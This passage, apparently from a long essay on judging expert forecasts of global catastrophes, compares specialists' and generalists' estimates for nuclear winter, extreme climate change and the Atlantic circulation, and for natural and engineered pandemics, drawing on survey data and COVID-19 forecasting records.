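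Averaging the soot can also give the wrong number of deaths. At about 39 Tg, Xia's results imply one to two billion deaths. But if each group is equally likely to be right, the expected number is at least 2.5 billion, because a 50% chance of five billion deaths at 150 Tg contributes that many even if nobody starves at 10 Tg. A generalist who thinks only one side is right should work out the consequences of each case separately. Weighting the two cases still requires a judgment about whom to trust.

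### Measurements that would narrow the gap

Researchers can obtain much of the missing evidence without a war. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announces a lecture that Toon was to give at Stanford in October, and mentions satellite data on buildings, samples of smoke from burning buildings, and aircraft measurements of wildfire smoke. Hess reports that Los Alamos was testing whether modern building materials burn and adding clouds to its model. The table matches such work to the points in dispute.

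| Point in dispute | What would help |
|---|---|
| Fuel in Indian and Pakistani cities | Satellite measurements of building types and volumes, and surveys of what is inside |
| Whether collapsed concrete buildings burn | Fire tests on modern materials and rubble |
| How much of the fuel becomes soot | Samples of smoke from burning buildings |
| How high the soot rises | Aircraft flights through wildfire smoke, and simulations of Hamburg and Hiroshima by both groups |

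The fuel surveys should probably come first, since Livermore's estimate of cooling fell from over 1°C to almost none when the fuel changed. Having both groups simulate the same city with the same fuel would also be cheap, and close to the formal model comparisons the National Academies recommended. According to the lecture announcement, nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, and no American federal agency has set up a research programme.

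## Which discipline's estimate counts? Extreme climate change

The physics of global warming is much better measured than the smoke from burning cities, and thousands of people study it, compared with a few dozen for the smoke. Specialists still give very different answers about how bad climate change could get, partly because physicists, economists and existential-risk analysts each estimate a different part of the problem.

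### The top end of climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney worked from two groups' climate models, one giving about 2°C and the other about 4°C. The committee allowed half a degree for error at each end and published a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most probable value.

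The range hardly changed for forty years. Then Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, combined evidence on clouds and other feedbacks, temperatures since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and it stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when they varied their assumptions. A year later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, narrowed its range in its sixth assessment.

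| | Range for climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C |

Most newer estimates of climate sensitivity are still centred where Charney's was. In *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) used climate models and past fluctuations in global temperature to get an estimate centred on 3.00°C. The climate scientist James Hansen is a prominent exception, and argued in 2025 for about 4.5°C.

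The top of the range is less secure than the bottom. All three of Sherwood's lines of evidence are hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C, but the strongest evidence against one above 4.5°C comes from past climates alone. Feedbacks are the main reason. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, but warmer air holds more water vapour and warmer seas have less ice, which adds to the warming. If f is the strength of all the feedbacks together, then

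climate sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − f).

With f at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the formula gives 2.4, 3, 4 and 6°C of warming. Equal steps in f produce larger and larger steps in warming, so a scientist who estimates f at 0.7, but could easily be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, could underestimate warming by 2°C or overestimate it by 1°C.

Waiting for more data may not help if climate sensitivity is high, which is the case that matters most. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes simulations of how much scientists would learn from future measurements of temperature and ocean heat. They could estimate a low sensitivity precisely by the end of the century, but another 80 years of measurements would not be enough to do the same for a high one.

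A narrower central range also gives little information about extreme values. If the IPCC's climate sensitivity range of 2.5 to 4°C has a 66% probability, with 17% on each side, a normal curve with a mean of 3.25°C and a standard deviation of 0.79°C fits it. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the sensitivity follows a normal curve, fits it just as well and has a longer upper tail.

| Chance that climate sensitivity exceeds | Normal curve | Lognormal curve |
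|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 17% | 17% |
| 5°C | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 6°C | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 8°C | Less than one in a billion | 0.008% |

The two curves agree exactly at 4°C but differ about twentyfold at 6°C and a hundred-thousandfold at 8°C. The IPCC also gave a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, which leaves a probability of up to about 5% above 5°C, more than either curve gives. A generalist who reads "2.5 to 4°C" and pictures a bell curve will therefore badly underestimate the extremes. To correct her, a specialist would need an argument about the tail itself, for instance that a sensitivity of 6°C would have made the last ice age far colder than it was.

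Warming also depends on emissions, not just sensitivity. One existential-risk analyst's book-length 2022 report on climate change put the most likely warming under current policies at about 2.7°C, with a 5% chance of 4°C. The analyst thought the chance of 6°C had fallen from over 10% to well below 1%, partly because scientists had narrowed the range for sensitivity and partly because clean energy had become much cheaper. Climate scientists have no special knowledge of coal prices or elections, so they have no particular authority on future emissions. Nobody else has a strong record of forecasting them either, since both groups in the XPT expected too much progress in green technology.

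### What would the warming cost?

People who agree on how much the climate will warm can still disagree about the damage. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus interviewed in depth 19 experts from economics, other social sciences and the natural sciences. He asked them how much world output would fall in several scenarios, including warming of 3°C by 2090 and warming of 6°C by 2090.

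| Loss of world output | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer | 0% | 0.8% |
| Median | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Mean | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Highest answer | 21% | 62% |

The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as the mainstream economists'. With only 19 people, a few unusual answers could have changed that ratio considerably, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

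Economists had a reasonable argument for low estimates. In a rich country, most production happens indoors, and farming and forestry make up only a few percent of the economy. People also have decades to move, build sea walls and plant different crops. But a sector's share of the economy reflects what people pay for its products now, which can be far less than the harm from losing them. Food is a small part of American spending because it is plentiful, and if half of it disappeared, people would give up almost anything else for what was left.

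Natural scientists know more about how 6°C of warming would affect forests, fisheries and harvests, while economists know more about how people respond to scarcity. An estimate of lost output needs both kinds of knowledge, so each group was trespassing in Ballantyne's sense, making judgments partly outside its expertise. The survey can't show which group was nearer the truth, because the world has not warmed by 3°C.

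According to Howard and Sylvan (2016), the US government's estimates of the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide relied on three models developed by just four economists. Another economist, Robert Pindyck, wanted to abandon such models and average experts' opinions of the damage instead. Howard and Sylvan proposed keeping the models and using surveys to set their most uncertain parameters. An earlier paper, *Climate Change Policy*, took a similar approach and showed how to include a wide range of damage estimates, including outliers, in a model. Earlier studies had typically found that allowing for uncertainty justified larger cuts in emissions.

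The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) surveyed economists who had published climate research in leading journals, and 738 replied. That is a much better sample of the discipline than four modellers, but because the survey covered only economists, it can't show whether their views have moved closer to those of natural scientists.

Economists have since come to disagree more. Models that add up the losses in each sector estimate the damage from 4°C of warming at roughly 5% of world output. Some statistical models, based on how past temperatures affected whole economies, estimate it at about 25%. The sector-by-sector models leave out tipping points and war, while the statistical models extrapolate from small temperature changes to a large one.

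### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that even a small chance of extreme warming could overwhelm everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He called the result a "dismal theorem". It combines three ideas:

1. The tail is thick. Scientists have to infer the chance of extreme warming from limited data, and their uncertainty about the shape of the curve makes extreme values more likely. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls slowly.
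2. Extreme warming could leave people with almost nothing to live on.
3. Money is worth more to people who have less. In one standard formula, cutting someone's consumption to a tenth makes an extra dollar a hundred times as valuable to her.

The table uses that formula with invented probabilities. Each "contribution" is the value of an extra dollar multiplied by the probability of the outcome. Each step down makes the outcome ten times less likely in the thick tail and a thousand times less likely in the thin tail.

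| Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Contribution, thick tail | Contribution, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 | 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 | 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 | 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.001 |

With the thin tail, the contributions shrink and the total never exceeds about 0.111. With the thick tail, each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to leave one guaranteed dollar for their descendants. Weitzman didn't recommend this. He knew that a floor under consumption would make the total finite, but pointed out that the total would then depend heavily on the level of the floor.

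Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Besides a thick tail, it requires the value of a dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if ruin were infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of death for higher pay. The same argument would justify unlimited spending against asteroids and every other conceivable catastrophe. Nordhaus added that governments could change course as they learned more. In his own climate-economy model, a catastrophe required high climate sensitivity, steeply rising damage and a failure to cut emissions, all at once.

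Nordhaus was right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but Weitzman's more modest point still holds. With a floor at one thousandth of today's consumption, the thick-tail total in the table is 11.1, and 10 of that comes from the least likely row. Raising the floor to one hundredth reduces the total to 1.1. So the answer still depends mostly on the outcomes that economists and climate scientists know least about. Changing course may also be harder than Nordhaus hoped if scientists can't confirm a high sensitivity within 80 years.

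### Do scientists neglect the worst cases?

Luke Kemp, who had criticised existential-risk research together with Cremer, later turned to climate science. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, asked whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or even human extinction, and called the subject "dangerously underexplored". Several of the 11 co-authors, including Johan Rockström and Timothy Lenton, are well-known climate and Earth-system scientists. They gave four reasons for concern:

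- changes in climate played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies, and in all five of the great mass extinctions
- warming could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics
- hunger, economic losses and extreme weather could combine to make several systems fail at once
- a hotter world would find it harder to recover from another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war

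The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because past societies that collapsed were mostly small and agricultural and had no world market to buy food from. The 2022 report's analyst also found that no hot or rapidly warming period since the Cretaceous began, 145 million years ago, had brought ecological disaster. Kemp and colleagues can answer that people are now releasing carbon faster than any known geological process did, which makes earlier warm periods a poor guide. The other three reasons concern chains of events that hardly anyone has modelled.

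Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers should neither neglect catastrophic risks nor overstate them. They argued that scientists had already published a great deal about extreme warming, much of it based on a very high emissions scenario that had become implausible. They also worried that emphasizing catastrophe more could do harm, for instance by making people despair. Kemp and colleagues answered that severe warming remained possible even with moderate emissions, if climate sensitivity or natural carbon releases turned out to be high. They also argued that catastrophe depends on how fragile societies are as well as on temperature, and saw little evidence that studying it was dangerous.

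Burgess and his co-authors were mostly right that many studies examine maize yields or heatwaves under very high emissions, but Kemp and his co-authors were also right that far fewer examine whether governments and trade would keep functioning if several harvests failed together. More studies of high-emission scenarios would do little to fill that gap.

### Existential-risk analysts on the low side

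Existential-risk analysts tend to give the highest estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, but they are among those telling others to worry less about extinction from climate change. Ord's estimate for climate change was only 1 in 1,000. The analyst who wrote the 2022 report struggled to get the risk of extinction from direct effects above 1 in 100,000. For indirect effects, such as a war between great powers, the analyst's best guess was also about 1 in 100,000, and at most around 1 in 1,000. *Climate change problem profile* gives a similar guess, that climate change adds at most something like 1 in 1,000 through its effect on other risks.

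The direct estimate has good support. According to climate models, a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds itself until the oceans evaporate, would take at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The air held about 415 when the analyst wrote, and burning all the recoverable fossil fuel probably wouldn't raise it to 3,000. In some models, clouds break up at around 1,200 parts per million, which adds another 8°C of warming. That added warming could kill hundreds of millions of people, but even 1,200 parts per million is hard to reach on current trends.

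The indirect estimate is much weaker. The analyst acknowledged that hardly anyone had studied how climate change might lead to a war between great powers, and built a rough model to fill the gap. Ord's argument about flawed calculations applies here. If there is a 10% chance that the model leaves out something important that would make the risk 1 in 1,000, the total risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000. The upper figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore more sensible to use than the best guess.

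Lower forecasts of warming may also reassure people too much, because the IPCC has raised its assessment of the danger at any given level of warming in successive reports. Someone who lowers her estimate of the risk because 4°C now looks less likely should also ask whether 2.7°C is worse than she used to think.

Kemp's group and the low-estimate analysts disagree less than their language implies. A famine that killed a billion people would be an "endgame" for many countries, but Ord would not count it as an existential catastrophe unless humanity never recovered. One commenter in the discussion of *Climate change problem profile* said that essentially no serious researcher expects climate change to cause extinction directly. The two groups disagree mainly about indirect effects and disasters that humanity would survive.

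### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. If the circulation collapsed, northern Europe would cool sharply and tropical rains would shift, possibly weakening the monsoons that water crops in India and West Africa. Specialists have been estimating the probability of a collapse for more than twenty years, long enough to compare their early estimates with later evidence.

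In 2004 Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007), in *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, interviewed 12 leading specialists, usually for five to seven hours each. To reduce overconfidence, they asked for extreme values before best guesses. They also asked how likely it was that a collapse would happen or become unavoidable by 2100, for different amounts of warming after 2000. Three specialists considered it impossible and one gave no answer. The other eight gave these probabilities:

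| Warming between 2000 and 2100 | Specialists' answers |
|---|---|
| 2°C | Four gave at least 5% |
| 4°C | Three gave at least 40% |
| 6°C | Four gave at least 50%, and two of them gave 90% |

People with similar training, looking at much the same evidence, gave estimates ranging from impossible to almost certain. Two specialists were also inconsistent, each giving noticeably different answers to two related questions, and one of them later couldn't readily reconstruct his reasoning.

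In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues let specialists give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Of the 22 who considered the Atlantic circulation, 16 gave probabilities, four thought probabilities inappropriate, and two thought a collapse wouldn't be dangerous. Across the five tipping points in the main study, a third of the ranges spanned at least 50 percentage points. Most specialists thought an Atlantic collapse had at least a 10% chance if warming was high. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledged that people worried about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. Five participants had also been among the 12 interviewed in 2004, so the two studies are not independent.

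The IPCC's assessments were less alarming. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) treated the Atlantic overturning circulation as a key vulnerability, but the IPCC did not consider abrupt climate changes likely in the twenty-first century. In 2021, it had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

Model results have since become more alarming. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) discusses climate simulations that run to 2300 rather than 2100. With the highest emissions, the deep part of the circulation shut down in every model, and at least one model showed a shutdown in every emissions scenario. In these simulations, surface water in the far north becomes too light to sink. Deep mixing collapses within 20 to 30 years, and the circulation takes another 50 to 100 years to shut down. A collapse could therefore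 become unavoidable this century and finish in the next, so it mattered that the 2004 question included collapses that had been triggered but not completed.

Many specialists long suspected that climate models made the circulation too stable. One of the 12 in 2004 gave collapse a high probability for roughly that reason, although most models at the time showed the circulation recovering. The newer simulations don't necessarily vindicate him. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks now ask whether the models have become too unstable, because some are too sensitive to carbon dioxide and to reductions in air pollution. They don't claim that this is likely.

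Observations can't settle the matter yet. Instruments across the Atlantic at 26°N have measured the circulation since 2004 and show a weak decline of only marginal statistical significance. Detecting a trend due to climate change probably takes 30 to 70 years of measurements. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, looked for statistical signs that the circulation is losing stability. But MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* that 61 specialists at a June 2026 workshop broadly agreed that such methods are not yet reliable for the real ocean. The specialists also agreed that the circulation will weaken, but disagreed about whether it already has and whether realistic emissions could make it collapse.

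The chance that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapses may depend on how fast carbon dioxide rises as well as on temperature. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, cite a usual threshold of 4°C, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C. In their own model, the circulation collapsed at about 2°C when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the present rate. When it rose by only 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation survived 5.5°C of warming. The exact figures depend on the large flow of fresh water that van Westen and colleagues added to offset their model's excessive stability. With less than half as much fresh water, the circulation recovered under a moderate emissions scenario. But if the rate matters as much as they found, it is a mistake to ask specialists for a single temperature threshold.

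There is still very little evidence for estimating a probability. In one set of ten simulations with moderate emissions, the circulation collapsed in two, so *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) suggests one might estimate the chance at 20%. Even if that model were perfect, this result would be compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Powell (2026), in *Stefan Rahmstorf Revises Ocean Current Collapse Risk to 50/50*, reports a higher figure from one of the 12 specialists interviewed in 2004. Rahmstorf is among the best-known researchers on the subject, but Burgman's workshops are a reason not to give an expert's estimate much extra weight for eminence.

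The 2022 report used climate models' estimate of a 1% to 5% chance of a collapse at 4°C of warming, which its author thought was probably too low. The newer simulations support both that suspicion and Kemp's complaint that people had studied the worst cases too little. They make much less difference to the risk of extinction. If a collapse had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, raising the probability of collapse from 3% to 20% would raise the existential risk from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 5,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and oceanographers can't supply a better one because it depends on whether countries would share food or fight over it.

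### Dividing up the question

Estimates of climate sensitivity and the ocean's response should start from climate scientists' judgments, with extra weight on evidence from past climates for the highest sensitivity values. Climate scientists' disagreement about the Atlantic is a reason to use a wide range of probabilities, and an outsider has no good grounds for narrowing it. Energy specialists and forecasters with tested records are better placed to estimate emissions over the next ten or twenty years, because they can check their predictions against new figures every year.

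Economists and crop scientists should estimate the damage together, at least up to about 3°C. Economists have no experience of a world economy beyond that, and the advantage their training gives them over the natural scientists in Nordhaus's survey shrinks as warming increases. Historians and political scientists know most about how governments fail and wars begin, but few have studied how extreme warming would affect either. Existential-risk analysts are useful for asking whether humanity would recover and for noticing when a frightening forecast falls well short of extinction. Their low estimates deserve more trust for the direct effects of heat, which physics and evidence from past climates constrain, than for war and collapse, where they have little more evidence than anyone else.

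## Past frequency or new causes? Pandemics

Human history includes hundreds of large epidemics but no nuclear winter or 6°C of warming, so a forecaster who starts from base rates has more data on pandemics than on most global hazards. However, the pandemics that most worry existential-risk analysts would come from a laboratory, and the historical record contains almost no information about those.

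### How often large epidemics happen

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) listed 476 epidemics since 1600. The records for 217 of them were good enough to calculate intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed 5.7 people per thousand a year. To see how intensity varies, they fitted a curve only to epidemics before 1946, because vaccines and drugs ended many later ones.

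The curve falls slowly in its tail, where the chance of exceeding a given intensity is proportional to that intensity to the power −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The rate at which new epidemics begin has varied much more. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza could be expected once in 91 years at the rate around 1918, but once in 400 years at the rate of 2000 to 2019. Marani and colleagues think environmental change could make new diseases emerge three times as often within decades, which would shorten the interval from 400 years to 127.

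They also give a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. But that figure refers to a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 was, roughly what might have happened without lockdowns and other precautions. They expect one of those every 209 years, and 1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 is 0.38. They expect a pandemic of COVID-19's actual intensity every 59 years, for which the same formula gives 82%.

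The curve is based on data from before most modern medicine, so it probably overstates how many people a natural disease would kill now. But air travel spreads disease faster, which would make the curve understate deaths, and the curve can't show which effect is larger.

### How fat is the tail?

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, went back further, to the plague of Athens in 429 BC, and listed 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death, at about 137.5 million, accounts for almost 40% of the deaths, and without it the average would be about 3 million.

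One event can also dominate a much shorter record. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises an estimate that diseases passing from animals to people kill an average of 3.3 million a year. Including the 1918 influenza raised that average almost tenfold. The estimate's lead author also co-wrote an article that cites the same research and argues for spending about $20 billion a year on prevention.

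A curve fitted directly to Cirillo and Taleb's death tolls has an infinite average, which is impossible because a disease can't kill more people than there are. They dealt with this by stretching the scale. If y is a death toll, L the smallest toll on the list and H the world's population, the stretched value is

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

For ordinary tolls, z is almost equal to y, but it grows without limit as y approaches H. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the curve to the stretched values and converted the results back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this raised the average toll from the recorded 13.9 million to 20.1 million. They concluded that governments should prepare for the extremes and never base precautions on an epidemiological model's average forecast.

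The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). He found that a power law, the kind of curve Cirillo and Taleb favoured, fits the tail, but a lognormal curve fits at least as well. When he simulated death tolls from the lognormal curve, he couldn't tell them apart from the real ones. The table uses his two fitted curves to calculate how often an epidemic large enough for the list would pass three higher thresholds.

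| Deaths | Power law | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| More than 100 million | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| More than 1 billion | 1.7% | 0.25% |

The curves nearly agree at 10 million deaths, where there are several epidemics to check them against, but differ sevenfold at a billion, where there are none. Climate sensitivity presents the same difficulty, which remains here despite 2,500 years of data.

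The data are also patchy. Corral notes that the list has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000. Medieval chroniclers presumably missed or forgot many smaller outbreaks, so the list overstates the share of epidemics that were huge. Cirillo and Taleb's practical advice holds whoever is right about the curve, because the average is a poor guide to the danger under either curve. But their description of pandemics as a potential threat to humanity's existence needs more evidence than this list, since humanity survived all 72 epidemics on it.

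### What survival can rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives a more careful version of Ord's argument from humanity's long survival. It puts an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural causes, including diseases nobody has identified. If the risk of extinction is μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 and 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, μt is 14.3 and the chance of surviving is about 0.6 in a million. The true yearly risk is therefore almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000.

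At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000, humans would have had a 10% chance of surviving the roughly 200,000 years they have existed, so the risk is probably lower than that. If we include the two million years of the whole genus *Homo*, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.011% a century. Ord's estimate of 0.01% a century for natural pandemics would account for nearly all of that, although his figure also covers disasters that people survive.

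One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long it takes a species to develop science. In the simplest, science had a constant small chance of arising each year, and correcting for survivorship raised the ceiling by less than a factor of two. The correction was small because, if extinction were very likely each year, the few species lucky enough to develop science would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history. The argument fails only if science almost never arises in under about 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

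A larger problem is that the ceiling applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. A pandemic could not easily spread among small bands of hunters who had little contact with each other, so their survival is weak evidence about the risk to eight billion people connected by airlines. Still, given the ceiling, someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14.

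The ceiling does not limit the risk from engineered pathogens. For almost all of those 200,000 years nobody could make one, so humanity's chance of surviving that period is the same whether engineered pathogens now pose a yearly risk of one in a million or one in a hundred. In Goldman's terms the ratio is 1, and humanity's survival should not change an estimate of that risk. Natural diseases are also a poor guide. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host too readily often hinders their spread, whereas a person who wanted to cause a catastrophe would have different aims.

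### Three ways to guess

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried three methods of estimating the risk of extinction from biotechnology.

| Method | Chance of extinction in a century |
|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks | 0.05% to 2% |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Extrapolation from past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% |

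The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. The survey's 2% is the median answer for engineered pandemics by 2100. Its 0.05% is for natural pandemics, so it doesn't really belong in the comparison. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the survey answers highly subjective and probably unreliable.

For the research estimate, they started from another group's finding that accidents in American laboratories had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to allow for research in other countries. Then they assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction or something comparable. They describe that last number as "somewhat arbitrary", and the final estimate is proportional to it. If it were 1 in 100, the range would be 0.016% to 0.8% per century, which overlaps with the survey's range.

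The extrapolation extends a pattern in which attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. By this pattern, about 1 in 70,000 attacks would kill five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on that scale would end in extinction. But only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite from 1972 to 2014 killed anybody, and it killed five people. Extrapolating this far also makes the result very sensitive to small changes in the pattern. Using the slightly slower decline that other researchers found for wars would make an attack that kills five billion people more than seven times as likely.

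None of the historical methods accounts for biotechnology becoming cheaper and easier to use, which is the development people fear most. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge this and regard their lower figures as conservative for that reason.

They conclude that preventing extinction is good value even at the lowest estimates, if future generations count fully. For a government that discounts future benefits by 5% a year, whether it is good value depends on the choice of method. Saving a year of life would cost $1,300 to $52,000 on the survey's figures, which is comparable with ordinary health care in rich countries, and $330,000 to $16 million on the laboratory figures.

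### The test of COVID-19

During COVID-19, specialists, practised forecasters and the public could all forecast the same global disaster and then see the results. In Recchia and colleagues' British survey of April 2020, specialists did better than the public but were overconfident. The table shows how often the later figure fell inside a range that the respondent had given a 75% chance of containing it.

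| | Specialists | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

Being good with numbers helped, but much less than relevant training. Most of the specialists expected too few deaths, but published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to be too high, and only 37% of them came within 50% of the true number of deaths. Disease specialists don't seem to lean consistently towards alarm or calm, but they underestimate how wrong they might be.

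Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich ran a longer series of surveys in the United States from February to May 2020. They surveyed 41 specialists in modelling infectious disease, 15 to 22 of whom took part each week, and averaged their probabilities. According to *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the group's median forecasts of cases at the end of the week were on average 51% too low in the first four surveys. In the next nine, they were off by an average of 2.5%, with some overestimates and underestimates cancelling out.

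The combined ranges were better than the medians. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the group gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year, and nearly even odds of more than 250,000. Later that month, a computer model used by the federal government predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The count reached about 337,000 by the end of the year. All thirteen of the group's 90% ranges for weekly cases contained the true number. McAndrew and Reich wonder whether the ranges were too wide, but perfectly calibrated ranges would contain all thirteen true numbers about a quarter of the time.

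Narrower ranges from the same surveys did miss the outcome. Recchia and colleagues note that in mid-March the group's 80% range for cases on 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, but the count was 33,404. A week later the count passed the highest figure that 15 of the 18 participants had thought possible. Averaging helped because a few people had much higher estimates than the rest, but it couldn't correct for faulty information that everyone relied on. The specialists' estimates of total infections in early March agreed with the models of the time, but later studies put the true number a hundred to a thousand times higher.

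In May, McAndrew and Reich also asked forecasters on Metaculus for the year's death toll. The specialists' median of 256,000 was closer to the final count than the Metaculus median of 197,000. Both groups' 80% ranges included the final count, but the specialists' range extended to 1.2 million and the Metaculus range to 460,000. This is a single question, and Metaculus users have beaten specialists on others.

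### Human judgment against models

A specialist's computer model might be more accurate than the specialist. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, from October 2020 to March 2021. People entered a best guess and a range on a website. The researchers averaged these answers, scored the result with a measure that penalises a range both for being wide and for missing the outcome, and compared it with a combination of other teams' models.

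Two weeks ahead, the human forecasters' average error score was 11% lower than the models' for cases but 26% higher for deaths. The models probably did better on deaths because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can calculate, whereas cases depend on how people react to news and rules. The forecasters were overconfident about both cases and deaths, giving ranges that were too narrow.

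Only 32 people took part, and 17 of them called themselves experts in forecasting or epidemiology. Most dropped out after one attempt, and a typical forecast combined six people's answers. The only two who took part every week were co-authors of the study. The study is therefore closer to a test of a small group of interested researchers than of generalists. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports that in this study and a British one, using only the self-described experts' forecasts didn't change the pattern.

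Larger crowds of practised forecasters have done about as well as the models. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, collected forecasts from 404 users of the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open in the first half of 2021. Their combined forecasts of American cases were off by an average of 33.5%, against 32.8% for a combination of up to 48 models. For deaths, the average error was 7% for the crowd and 10% for the models. With only six forecasts each of cases and deaths, neither difference means much.

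*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes an older comparison in which a group of people predicted two American influenza seasons better than computer models did. The group did worse than the models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was new to most of the Americas. People had seen many influenza seasons, so these results are what one would expect if human forecasters depend on precedent, though one outbreak is weak evidence.

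### Did generalists see it coming?

Forecasters and existential-risk analysts sometimes say that people in their circles recognised the pandemic in January or February 2020, while health authorities were still reassuring the public. If they did, that would be a good argument for listening to generalists about new dangers.

The claim is partly plausible. The American modellers' early forecasts of cases were half what they should have been, and the World Health Organization (WHO) didn't call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March. But the WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January, so anyone who became alarmed in February was behind it. Official announcements can also lag behind specialists' forecasts, because an agency may wait for agreement among governments, or for proof of spread on several continents, long after its own scientists think a pandemic is likely. A fair test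 would compare generalists' and specialists' probabilities from the same day.

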